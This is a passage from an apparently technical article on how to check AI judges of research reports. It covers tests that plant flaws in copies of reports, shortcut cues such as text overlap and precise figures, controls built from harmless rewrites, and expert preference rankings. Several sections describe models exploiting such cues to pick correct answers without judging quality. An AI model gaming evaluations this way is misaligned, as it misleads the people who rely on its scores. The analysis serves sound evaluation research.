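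The judge reads each pair of proposals twice, once in each order, and picks the sounder one each time. Opus 5 and Fable 5 picked the original in both orders for 78% to 79% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Fable 5 declined to answer on 7.8% of pairs, and its figure uses Opus 5's choices for those. When each presentation is counted separately, the two models were right 86% to 88% of the time.

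These figures are much higher than REFLECT's, but the tests are too different for the gap to measure progress. The proposals are much shorter than a typical research report, and the judge sees both versions together. But Ebadian and colleagues also made the test harder by removing pairs that a panel of models had found easy.

The order in which the two texts were shown affected older models more. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original in about 66% of single presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the one that put the original first.

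Ebadian and colleagues also had judges score proposals separately, using a method that addresses much of the objection about coarse marks. Each judge scored each proposal three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and a tie between the averages earned half a point. Every judge still did worse than in direct comparison, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 remained the best, at 68.8%. Coarse marks and strict treatment of ties probably lower REFLECT's scores, but judges also seem to miss flaws that they would notice if they could compare the flawed version with a sound one.

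Each judge's results on the same pairs correlated only weakly between the two methods (0.17 to 0.26). A judge's success in comparing texts is therefore a poor guide to which flaws it would catch when reading a single text.

On 896 of the harder pairs, telling Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one proposal contained a flaw raised their accuracy, and naming the category of the flaw raised it further. Like the effect of Alharbi's instruction to cross-check, this suggests that judges can find some errors that they miss when the prompt asks for a general opinion. But someone judging a new report doesn't know whether it has a serious flaw, or what kind.

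Judges also did better when they reasoned more before answering, though the gains were smaller at higher reasoning levels. Model quality made a larger difference, and Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

Some of the pairs in *Tampered ML* are invalid, so not every wrong answer is the judge's fault. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on reviews of a sample by people with graduate training in machine learning. In most of the other pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but did not agree that it had clearly made the experiment worse. A judge that was right on every valid pair and on half of the rest would score 93%, well above Opus 5's 78%.

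## Whether a correct choice shows judgement of quality

Picking the original is evidence of good judgement only if the chooser can't identify it without judging quality. Every degraded report is an edited copy of the original, and editing leaves patterns unrelated to quality that a chooser could use to identify the original. A chooser who is good at noticing planted flaws may also be much worse at noticing the flaws that agents produce by themselves.

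### The overlap cue

Suppose that an original report has 200 sentences and that an editor makes three degraded versions, changing 10 randomly chosen sentences in each. The original has 190 sentences in common with every degraded version, or 95%. Two degraded versions have less in common, because they share a sentence only if the editor left it alone both times. The probability of this is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025,$$

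so they share about 90% of their sentences. On average, the original has 95% of its sentences in common with the other three reports, while a degraded version has

$$\frac{95 + 90.25 + 90.25}{3} \approx 91.8\%.$$

The original is therefore the most typical report in the set, and a program that only compares strings of text can find it.

The cue is clearer than a gap of three points suggests. At about 27 places in the text, exactly one of the four reports differs from the other three, and that report is almost always a degraded one. A chooser can therefore find the original in nearly every set by eliminating each report that is the only one to differ at any of these places.

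If the editor changes a share $f$ of the sentences in each copy, the gap between the two kinds of overlap is

$$(1-f) - (1-f)^2 = f(1-f),$$

which grows until half of the text has changed. Heavier editing makes it more certain that the original is the best report, but it also makes the original easier to find by comparison.

APTBench's edits are not random, and they differ in size. The version with missing key points can replace most of the original's text. Even so, a judge could still find the original by picking the report that shares the most text with the others. If the accuracy and logic versions each keep 95% of the original's sentences and the missing-key-points version keeps 40%, the original shares an average of 77% of its sentences with the other reports, and the next highest average is 74%.

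A pair of reports has no such cue, because each overlaps equally with the other. A judge scoring reports one at a time can't use it either. Overlap therefore can't explain the results of REFLECT's main experiment or of *Tampered ML*. It could affect APTBench, where the model reads four reports together after two worked examples. If the right answer in both examples is also the most typical report, a base model might learn to choose the most typical report instead of judging quality.

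Nobody seems to have tested whether models use the overlap cue on sets of whole reports. The evidence comes from exams taken by people and from much shorter texts.

*Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) proposes that the answer options in some intelligence tests reveal the right answer even without the question. It states three principles for deducing the answer, applies them to two tests, and reports an experiment that supports the idea. This can happen when a test writer starts from the right answer and changes one part at a time to create the wrong ones. Suppose a history test offers "Vienna, 1815", "Vienna, 1848", "Paris, 1815" and "London, 1830". Vienna and 1815 each appear twice, and only "Vienna, 1815" has both, which suggests that it is the right answer.

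Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a language model using *TemporalBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models understand short videos. People wrote detailed captions, and language models made wrong versions by changing a detail, such as three slices of ginger to two, or by reversing the order of events. GPT-4o picked the true caption out of four 83.3% of the time without seeing the video.

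To find out why, they kept the true caption and one wrong caption, and made the other two options by editing the wrong one, which put it at the centre of the set. GPT-4o then picked the true caption only 17.7% of the time and the central wrong one 66.4% of the time. (The 17.7% is from the paper's table, but its text gives 6.4%.) The true caption was just as plausible as before, so GPT-4o must have relied mainly on how the options resembled each other.

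To fix this, Cai and colleagues split each question into pairs and gave credit only when the model chose the true caption in every pair. Without the video, GPT-4o still chose correctly in 67.7% of single pairs. It chose correctly in every pair for 26.5% of the captions, compared with 9.5% expected from guessing. Using pairs removed the overlap cue, but other cues evidently remained, perhaps because some of the wrong captions described unlikely events.

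These captions averaged about 42 words, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can make the same comparison across four long reports. But the models that did best on APTBench's reports also tended to be good at using long inputs. That skill would help a model that compares the texts for differences as much as one that judges their quality.

### Hiding the question

Researchers usually check whether answer options contain clues to the correct answer by showing a model the options without the question. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports this check for an AI system called Aristo on school science questions. The researchers retrained Aristo on the options alone, and its scores fell sharply, so the options contained few clues. The report warns that questions written by crowd workers are more likely to contain such clues, because the workers may use stock words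 such as "not" in the wrong answers.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, showing them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a majority baseline, by up to 33 percentage points. The models' preferences for individual options did not fully explain this, which suggests that they also used relationships among the options. Overlap is one such relationship.

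*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more extreme example. A model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, without seeing the question or its image. The paper also suggests that wrong answers written by language models make the problem worse. This is a concern for sets of reports, because a language model writes all the wrong options.

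By comparison, making the correct option the longest, a common giveaway in student exams, has a small effect. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, the average score was 0.66 on questions with this flaw and 0.62 on other questions.

Answering without the question is sometimes legitimate, though. In *Multiple-Choice Answers*, Smith (1998) printed the options of five questions from an Ohio school examination and invited readers to guess the answers. One question gave a repair bill of $92.56, including $31.72 for parts and 2.4 hours of labor, and asked for the hourly labor charge. The options were $60.84, $38.57, $13.22 and $25.35, and the last is correct. Each wrong option comes from doing only part of the calculation. For example, $60.84 is the total for labor, and $13.22 is the cost of parts divided by the hours. Someone who worked this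 out from the options would show skill in arithmetic.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 56% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, when it saw only the answer options. The researchers also read the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. Some of it relied on shallow cues, as when a model picked a car engine because the other options all belonged in a kitchen. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it then chose the correct answer, and in 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one.

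*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a procedure. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer, and then guess the question. If they choose the right answer but guess a question with a different meaning, the procedure flags the item as having a shortcut. When GPT-5 judged whether the guessed question matched the original, it agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

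A model that can use a shortcut may not need it. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to test for this, and found no sign that 12 models relied on such shortcuts when the question was present. This is more reassuring for short questions, which a capable model can answer directly, than for reports, because judging four long texts is hard and comparing them for differences may be easier.

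Hiding the question works less well as a check on report sets, because a reader can usually infer the question from the report, and can see contradictions, typos and vague wording without knowing it. A high score without the question would therefore not show that the set was faulty.

The check is more useful when the degraded version omits key points. In the invented example about offices in Marlow, one version describes vacancies in the old centre and the business parks but never mentions remote work or advises investors. These omissions are a serious failure if the user asked about both, but they don't matter if the user only wanted a description of the city's offices. A chooser that rejects this version equally often with and without the question is probably not checking whether the report answers it. It may have guessed the question from the other three reports, or noticed that this one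 is different.

### Precise figures and the editor's style

Overlap can identify the original by itself. Most other cues rule out only some of the degraded reports.

APTBench's accuracy flaws mostly make the wording vague, so a program could reject the flawed reports just by counting figures. A chooser that prefers precise figures could therefore be right about every accuracy flaw in APTBench and still choose badly outside the test. Suppose that Marlow stopped publishing vacancy rates in 2022. An honest report says that vacancies have probably risen since then, but that nobody has measured by how much. Another report gives a rate of 19.4% for 2024, which the agent invented. The chooser will pick the second report, and it could make the same mistake in every similar case.

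A builder can test for the cue by removing a figure that the evidence supports from half of the degraded reports and adding a figure that it doesn't support to the other half. A chooser that always picks the more precise report will then score 50%. REFLECT's fabrication edits only partly work for this test, because some leave both versions equally precise. The selenium edit, for example, replaces one exact name with another.

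The specificity cue can't explain the highest scores in APTBench. A chooser that can reject only the vague reports misses three kinds of flaw, and its expected score is about 31%. Adding a spelling checker lets it reject most of the reports with poor readability, which raises the expected score to about 42%. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B scored close to that in English, so these two cues would be enough to produce their results, though the models may not have used them. To reach 95%, a chooser must also reject the reports with faulty logic or missing key points, either by understanding what is wrong with them or by using a stronger cue such as overlap.

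The editing model's style could reveal the original without any judgement of quality. If the editor copies most sentences of an APTBench report word for word, the original will be the version most similar to the others. If it rewords everything, the degraded reports may resemble each other in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and the original will differ from them. The worked examples could show a model which of these patterns to look for. REFLECT's edits leave fewer traces because they are confined to one passage.

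*HNC* (2026), a project on matching captions to images, measured this kind of giveaway while building its wrong captions. After each change to the procedure, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the captions alone and used its accuracy to measure the remaining bias. When they relaxed their rules for choosing a plausible substitute word, BERT's accuracy was about 66%. Someone building report sets could run the same test using features that say little about quality, such as punctuation and the frequency of common words. A classifier trained on some of the sets should find the original in about 25% of the rest. A much higher figure would mean that the original can be identified from style alone.

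### Harmless rewrites

A more direct control is to edit the original without making it worse. A good chooser should have little preference between the original and this harmless rewrite. Suppose a chooser prefers the original to a degraded report in 85% of pairs. It is reacting to the flaws if it prefers the original to a harmless rewrite in 50% of pairs, but mostly to the editing itself if that rate is 80%.

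In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this control to automatic measures of coherence. These measures calculate how far a collection of machine-written texts is from a collection of human-written ones, rather than choosing between texts. The researchers took 500 human passages of 100 to 400 words and damaged them in nine ways. For flaws that needed careful rewriting, such as contradictions and reversed causes, a language model changed one, two or three sentences in each passage.

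The same model also paraphrased one, two or three sentences of the same passages, keeping their claims and logic. The harmless and harmful versions therefore had similar amounts of editing. For each measure, the researchers put all the distances on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the edited passages and a collection of human text, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance between two random collections of human text. They then subtracted the result for the most heavily paraphrased passages:

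$$\Delta z = z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{benign}}.$$

They counted a flaw as detected only if the 95% confidence interval for this difference was entirely above zero.

The table gives $z$ for three measures at the highest level of damage. Two are versions of MAUVE, an established measure, that use different language models to represent the texts. The third, CHORD, is the researchers' own. Values are comparable only within a row.

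| Measure | Causes reversed | Contradiction | Sentences reordered | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| MAUVE with ELECTRA | 3.0 | 2.6 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| CHORD | 25.6 | 84.3 | 358 | 6.0 |

MAUVE with GPT-2 gives almost the same value to a harmless paraphrase as to a contradiction. Without the last column, it would appear to be good at detecting contradictions. A test of judges that included only originals and degraded reports could mislead in the same way.

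CHORD and the editing model both came from the Qwen family, so the researchers also checked whether CHORD was picking up traces of the editor. They repeated the edits with a model from Mistral. CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of flaw and severity that required a language model, compared with 10 of 12 before, so its success probably did not depend on the shared model family. Builders of report sets could likewise check whether a chooser's accuracy changes when a different model plants the same flaws.

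Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, included harmless edits in a test of scoring methods that they had assembled from AI judges and existing measures. They had a language model make outputs worse, and had it make other versions that should be equally good by rephrasing, reordering, replacing words with synonyms or changing the style. They called the share of worse versions that scored below the original *sensitivity*. For the harmless versions, they calculated

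$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2| + \cdots + |a_N - b_N|}{N},$$

where $a_i$ is the normalized score of an original output and $b_i$ is the score of its harmless version. Sensitivity was between 81.0% and 97.8% on three tasks, and stability was better than a random baseline on all of them.

Sensitivity and stability can both be high even when a judge has the problem the control is meant to detect. Sensitivity counts every drop in score, however small, while stability depends on the size of the change. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a judge takes 0.02 off any edited text, whether or not the edit made it worse. Its sensitivity is 100% and its stability is 0.98, yet it can't tell damage from harmless rewording. It would be safer to use the same statistic for both, by also reporting how often the harmless versions scored below the original.

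Harmless rewrites are hard to produce reliably. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024), another collection of image captions, lists failures that people had to correct. One rewrite was identical to the original. Another added "while sitting on a couch" to a caption about a woman enjoying a video game. Such additions are harder to spot in a long report. Earlier tests also showed that language models can change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar.

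Harmless edits are also hard to define. One example from Liu and colleagues changes "wrong and horrible" to "incorrect and deeply wrong". The meaning is about the same, but some readers would find the new version stiffer and mark it down for style. Liu and colleagues also point out that a contradiction must change what a text claims, so no harmless edit can match it in every respect.

### Removing the overlap cue

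Harmless rewrites can also remove the overlap cue. The builder replaces the untouched original with a copy in which the editor has harmlessly reworded 10 of the 200 sentences. Every option then has 10 edited sentences, and any two options share about 90% of their text. The editor's style is also a weaker clue, because the same editor has worked on all four options. The specificity cue remains, because the reworded copy keeps the original's figures.

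Instead of preventing a chooser from using overlap, a builder can test whether it does by copying Cai and colleagues' experiment. The set would contain the original, one degraded report, and two reports made by adding further flaws to the degraded one. The original is still the best, because each of the others has at least one planted flaw. But the first degraded report now overlaps most with the others, so a chooser that goes by overlap will pick it instead of the original.

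The table shows the average share of sentences that a report has in common with the other three if each round of editing changes 10 of 200 sentences at random.

| Type of set | Best report | Most typical of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate edits of the original | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Two options built from a degraded report | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| All four options edited equally | 90.3% | 90.3% |

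Running the second type of set on the best base models in APTBench would take little work, since it needs new degraded reports but no new originals. If DeepSeek-V3.1 still picked the original about 95% of the time, overlap could not explain its choices. If it switched to the degraded report at the centre, its existing score would be weak evidence that it can judge quality.

### Planted flaws and real ones

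Even without shortcuts, planted flaws may differ from the ones that matter in practice. Researchers have faced this problem before with a similar test, in which a model of text coherence had to tell a passage from a copy with its sentences shuffled. Liu and colleagues trace this test through work from 2008 onwards, including early models that tracked how a text mentions people and things, and later neural networks. The test was attractive because the original order supplied the right answer.

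But shuffling a passage creates errors that writers seldom make, such as a "she" before anyone has been mentioned. A model can learn to spot these and still miss a contradiction between two sentences in a sensible order. For example, the value of MAUVE with ELECTRA for reordered sentences is more than five times its value for a harmless paraphrase, but its value for contradictions is almost the same as for the paraphrase.

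Flaws written by a language model can be just as artificial. One example from the same study breaks the flow of a passage by adding "but the moon is made of green cheese" to a sentence about a suicide. Current research agents are unlikely to write that, so if a judge notices it, that is only weak evidence that the judge would also notice a subtle change of subject in a real report.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tested whether artificial damage can replace human ratings when evaluating automatic metrics. The metrics score a text by comparing it with a reference, as BLEU does by counting matching sequences of words. Language models rewrote reference texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases.

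For each metric $i$, the researchers calculated two rank correlations. One, $r^i_{\text{syn}}$, shows how well the metric's scores follow the known levels of damage. The other, $r^i_{\text{hum}}$, shows how well its scores follow human ratings of real outputs. They then compared the two lists:

$$MC = \rho(\mathbf{r}_{\text{hum}}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{syn}}),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. This "meta-correlation" is 1 if artificial damage and human ratings put the metrics in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

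Three models did the damage, each with and without examples in the prompt, which gives six results for each task.

| Task | Meta-correlation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Translating Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
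| Translating English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translating English to Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |

On summaries of news articles, the meta-correlation was as high as 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B made the degraded versions and as low as 0.04 when Llama 3.3 70B did. Whether the method works can therefore depend on which model makes them. The wording of the prompt mattered much less, at least for the Czech questions, where five versions gave similar results.

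The figures for translation into Ukrainian are high partly because one family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters. Those metrics fail on both the damaged texts and the real ones, which makes the two rankings easier to match. Eigler and colleagues attribute the low figures for English to Czech to the high quality of the real translations, which makes them hard to rank. Similarly, if the strongest research agents all write fairly good reports, a judge's ability to detect artificial damage may be a poor predictor of how well it ranks those reports. But the study covered short texts and metrics that rely on a reference, so its figures may not apply to AI judges that read long reports.

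The results of Ryan and colleagues also suggest that planted flaws are easier to detect than real differences. Their scoring methods noticed deliberate damage in 81% to 98% of cases on three tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, their agreement with human ratings of real outputs on the same tasks was much lower, with Kendall correlations ($\tau$) of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.37. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is

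$$\frac{1+\tau}{2},$$

or roughly two thirds here. Some of this gap must come from the human ratings, which are never perfectly consistent, so even an ideal judge would not agree with them every time.

A judge can also fail on planted flaws and still rank real systems well. Liu and colleagues compared several measures with 3,240 human judgements of texts from eight versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One measure, CHORD, produced a ranking of the eight versions that correlated at 0.98 with people's views on which texts made sense. Another, Fréchet-BERT Distance, reached 0.93, although it could not distinguish planted contradictions from harmless paraphrases. GPT-2's mistakes were probably so crude that a measure could rank the versions without detecting contradictions. Detecting them is likely to matter more for current agents, whose errors are often fluent and plausible.

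The main argument for planting flaws is that it provides labels that are hard to get any other way. Answers from weaker models contain natural mistakes, but somebody still has to decide which answer is better. Whoever plants a flaw already knows which version is better, and a second person only has to check that one change.

Builders can also make the flaws more realistic by copying failures they have observed, as *Time to REFLECT* did when choosing its flaw types. They could go further and start from a real mistake. If an agent has confused two similar molecules, for example, an expert can correct that sentence and leave the rest of the report alone. The flaw in the uncorrected version is then one that an agent really produced. This takes more work, because somebody has to find the mistake first. But it also makes the edited report the better one, so in a test that mixed such pairs with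 ordinary ones, a chooser would gain nothing by always preferring the unedited text.

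## Comparison with preferences between two whole reports

In preference judging, a judge compares two reports that different systems wrote about the same question. This is closer to the decision people face when comparing research agents than picking the original from a set of degraded versions is. But nobody knows in advance which report is better, so researchers use agreement between judges as a substitute for correctness.

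### From votes to a ranking

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a typical platform. A user types a question, two randomly chosen agents answer it, and their reports appear side by side without the agents' names. The user votes for one report, declares a tie or rejects both. Other projects control the voting more tightly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators judge each pair, the majority decides, and ties are not allowed. To join, annotators must match 80% of a set of reference verdicts, which makes votes more consistent partly by selecting people who share the project's standards.

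The simplest summary of the votes is a win rate, but it depends on which opponents a system faced. Suppose system X beats Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, and Y beats Z in 225 of 300. X usually beats Y, but Y has the higher win rate (66% to 60%) because most of its comparisons were against Z, a weak opponent.

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each system a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

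$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j},$$

which is Luce's rule for two options. In the example, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for X against Y and 3 to 1 for Y against Z. If Z has strength 1, then Y has 3 and X has 4.5. The model predicts that X would beat Z with probability 4.5/5.5, or 82%, although the two never met. With more systems the results rarely fit this neatly, and software looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

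Published rankings usually convert strengths to ratings:

$$R_i = C + 400 \log_{10} s_i.$$

The constant $C$ only sets the middle of the scale, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted such ratings to 2,038 votes on data-analysis reports, cast by 779 people who had supplied their own tasks and data. Claude Opus 5 came first with 1,858 points and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 1,725. That gap means odds of 2.15 to 1, so voters should prefer Opus 5's report about 68% of the time.

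A ranking can look precise even when the individual verdicts behind it are unreliable. *Deep Research Comparator* ranked three agents from votes on 176 questions, and also had its annotators judge reports on four fixed questions. Annotators comparing the top-ranked agent with the bottom-ranked one split evenly on three of the four and 60 to 40 on the other. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote them, and gave the same verdict on 13, with a kappa of 0.47.

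### *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked what such preferences can validate. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, and the benchmark averages them:

- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers;
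- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question;
- citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims;
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading reports by three of six systems and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals provides three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged every pair.

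The benchmark's scores matched expert preferences on 51.6% of pairs, while the experts matched each other on 55.0%. These figures count a tie as a third verdict, so random guessing would score about 33% if all three verdicts were equally common. Many of the disagreements probably involved a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% when pairs on which only one expert declares a tie get half credit. But half credit on every disagreement would raise 55.0% to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% figure must come from a different calculation.

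It is tempting to read 55.0% as the most that any judge could achieve. Human agreement is not a ceiling, though. Suppose there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the report that most experts would prefer with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If each expert independently picks the majority's favorite with probability $q = 0.8$, two experts agree 68% of the time, but a judge that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single expert 80% of the time. Averaging several experts' scores also removes some of the noise. Du and colleagues take the human preference for each pair from the average scores of three experts, and their evaluator agrees with that preference slightly more often (71.3%) than the experts agree with each other (68.4%).

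### Systems, single reports and single qualities

Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for checking a ranking of systems, but not for checking scores for single reports or single qualities. The Kendall correlation between the benchmark and the experts was 0.40 for system averages and 0.25 for individual reports.

Averaging explains much of this difference. Suppose experts prefer the better of two systems on 60% of questions. A majority of verdicts across 100 independent questions will then favor that system about 97% of the time. The same votes can therefore produce a good ranking of systems while providing little evidence about any one report.

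Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. The benchmark ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second of the six systems, but the experts ranked it fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers had put all reports into the same format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read. Looking at the results without Elicit is reasonable, but dropping a system because it caused disagreement will naturally raise the correlation.

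Agreement also depends on how similar the systems are in quality. For the two best systems, the experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs and the benchmark matched them on 43.4%. When the best system was compared with the worst, the experts agreed on 73.1% and the benchmark matched them on 83.7%. Testing an AI judge on systems of very different quality could therefore make it look much better.

Overall preferences are a particularly poor check on single qualities, because an expert may prefer a report for several reasons. To test this, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate each of the four qualities as well as pick a favorite. In a "near-expert" group, four experts each judged reports on five questions in or near their field. In a "deep-expert" group, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each benchmark score matched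 the expert's overall preference and the expert's rating of that quality.

| Benchmark score | Near experts, overall preference | Near experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

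The recall score is almost useless for predicting overall preferences between reports, but it agrees much better with the experts' view of whether a report covered what it should. Comparing citation precision with the experts' view of that specific quality barely improves agreement, partly because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the AI judge. When 15 researchers later checked the same claims as the judge, they agreed with it on 75% of citations.

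The benchmark's overall score matched near experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and deep experts' preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues infer that AI judges resemble a general researcher more than a specialist. With so few pairs, this gap could easily be due to chance, and the two groups also judged different questions. A follow-up gives their inference some support. Experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about whether a passage was relevant. Near experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

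The experts also valued different things. One mostly preferred the reports they had rated as relevant and complete, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. More careful reading won't remove this kind of disagreement.

### Preferences about logic

Another approach is to narrow the question. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, had people compare only the logic of two reports, on eight dimensions in three groups:

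- organization: whether the report takes a clear position on the question, whether its sections serve that position, and whether it avoids contradicting itself;
- explanation: whether it introduces ideas before using them, and whether each step follows from the last;
- support: whether the main claims have enough evidence, whether the report explains how the evidence leads to the conclusions, and whether it admits limits and counterarguments.

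The questions came from existing benchmarks and two question-and-answer sites, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Four models wrote the reports. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read both reports and wrote a guide for every dimension, with a specific question, places to look, and examples of good and bad reasoning. Three annotators then judged the pair on each dimension and overall, and the majority decided. All 25 annotators in the pool had at least a master's degree.

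These guides made annotators more consistent. In a test on 200 pairs, they agreed on 70.1% of overall verdicts without a guide, 78.7% with general definitions of the eight dimensions, and 81.7% with the specific guides. Multi-rater kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and then 0.71. By dimension, it was highest for evidence, at 0.78, and lowest for internal consistency, at 0.42, perhaps because finding a contradiction can require comparing passages many pages apart.

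Higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate. If a guide points three people to the same paragraph, they are likely to agree even if the real problem is elsewhere. The guides also seem to have changed what people chose. The kappa formula implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 53% without a guide and 37% with the specific guides. Chance agreement can exceed 50% only if one verdict gets more than half of all votes, so either "A", "B" or "tie" must have had a majority without a guide. With the specific guides, the three verdicts were much more evenly spread.

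### Training a judge on agreement

The team also trained an AI judge, LogicJudge, from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. People had labeled only the test pairs, so the training labels came from three other models: o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models chose the same report, regardless of the order in which the two reports appeared. This left about 30,000 training pairs. The researchers first trained LogicJudge to imitate the models' written evaluations, then rewarded it for reaching the same verdicts in the required format.

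In the test, a judge had to match the human verdict with the two reports shown in both orders. LogicJudge succeeded on 74.5% of pairs from the research benchmarks, 75.0% from Zhihu and 73.0% from Quora. It led narrowly in each group. The best scores among the other judges were 73.5%, 74.0% and 71.3%, and on the 102 benchmark pairs LogicJudge led by a single pair. Models that agree unanimously can share a mistake, and filtering for agreement keeps such mistakes in the training data.

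Zhao, Huan and colleagues needed cases with known answers to learn what the judges were responding to. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro make two kinds of altered copies of 300 reports, and two people screened the copies. The first kind had a flaw in a single dimension, such as a missing step in a causal argument. A judge failed if, on that dimension, it preferred the flawed copy or declared a tie. The second kind kept the reasoning and changed only the presentation, by repeating points in other words, adding headings, or labeling existing statements as "evidence". A judge failed on these only if it preferred the altered copy.

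Padding misled the judges more consistently than any other change in presentation, and adding cautious wording had the least effect. DeepSeek-V3 missed planted flaws of nearly every type. The reasoning model o3 often missed gaps between steps, perhaps because it filled them in itself. Most of the changes had little effect on LogicJudge, but padding and breaks between neighboring sentences affected it more. Human preferences alone could not have shown these weaknesses, because two reports by different systems differ in length, layout and argument at once.

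### When AI judges agree with each other

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *LitReview Arena* that agreement can be misleading. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous literature reviews, some written by AI systems and some by people, and made about 3,000 judgements, each with five verdicts. The human reviews ranked first on all five criteria. In comparisons between an AI review and a human one that had an overall winner, the AI review won only 23% of the time.

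An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, reversed this result on 500 of the comparisons, ranking GPT-5.2 first overall and the human reviews eighth of ten. Another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen3-235B on 74.7% of overall verdicts, so the reversal was not peculiar to one model. Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts on 60.6%. Measuring only the agreement between the two AI judges would have made them seem fairly reliable.

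People's agreement also depends on what they are judging. The experts agreed with each other on 86.1% of overall verdicts but only 55.6% of verdicts on whether citations supported the claims. On citation support, the two AI judges again agreed on 74.7% of verdicts, more than the experts did. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute this higher agreement to the AI judges' shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text.

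Testing whether a judge can pick the original from degraded copies could easily miss the same bias. If an AI system wrote the original and a language model edited the copies, every option has roughly the same style, so a judge could pick the original every time and still rank all human authors near the bottom.

### A thorough report with an error, or a thin report without one

Suppose two agents report on offices in the invented city of Marlow. Report A covers vacancies, rents, lending and planning rules in detail, but states that the city will subsidize converting empty offices into flats, when the city actually rejected that plan. Report B gives only the vacancy trend and a warning about leases that end soon, and everything in it is true.

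Say that A makes nine useful true points and B makes four. If a reader thinks the false claim cancels out $c$ useful points, the reader should prefer A when

$$9 - c > 4,$$

that is, when $c$ is less than 5. For a student who wants an overview, $c$ might be 1. For an investor about to buy an empty office and convert it, $c$ might be 20. The student picks A and the investor picks B, and neither has misread anything. A vote among such readers mainly shows which kind was more common.

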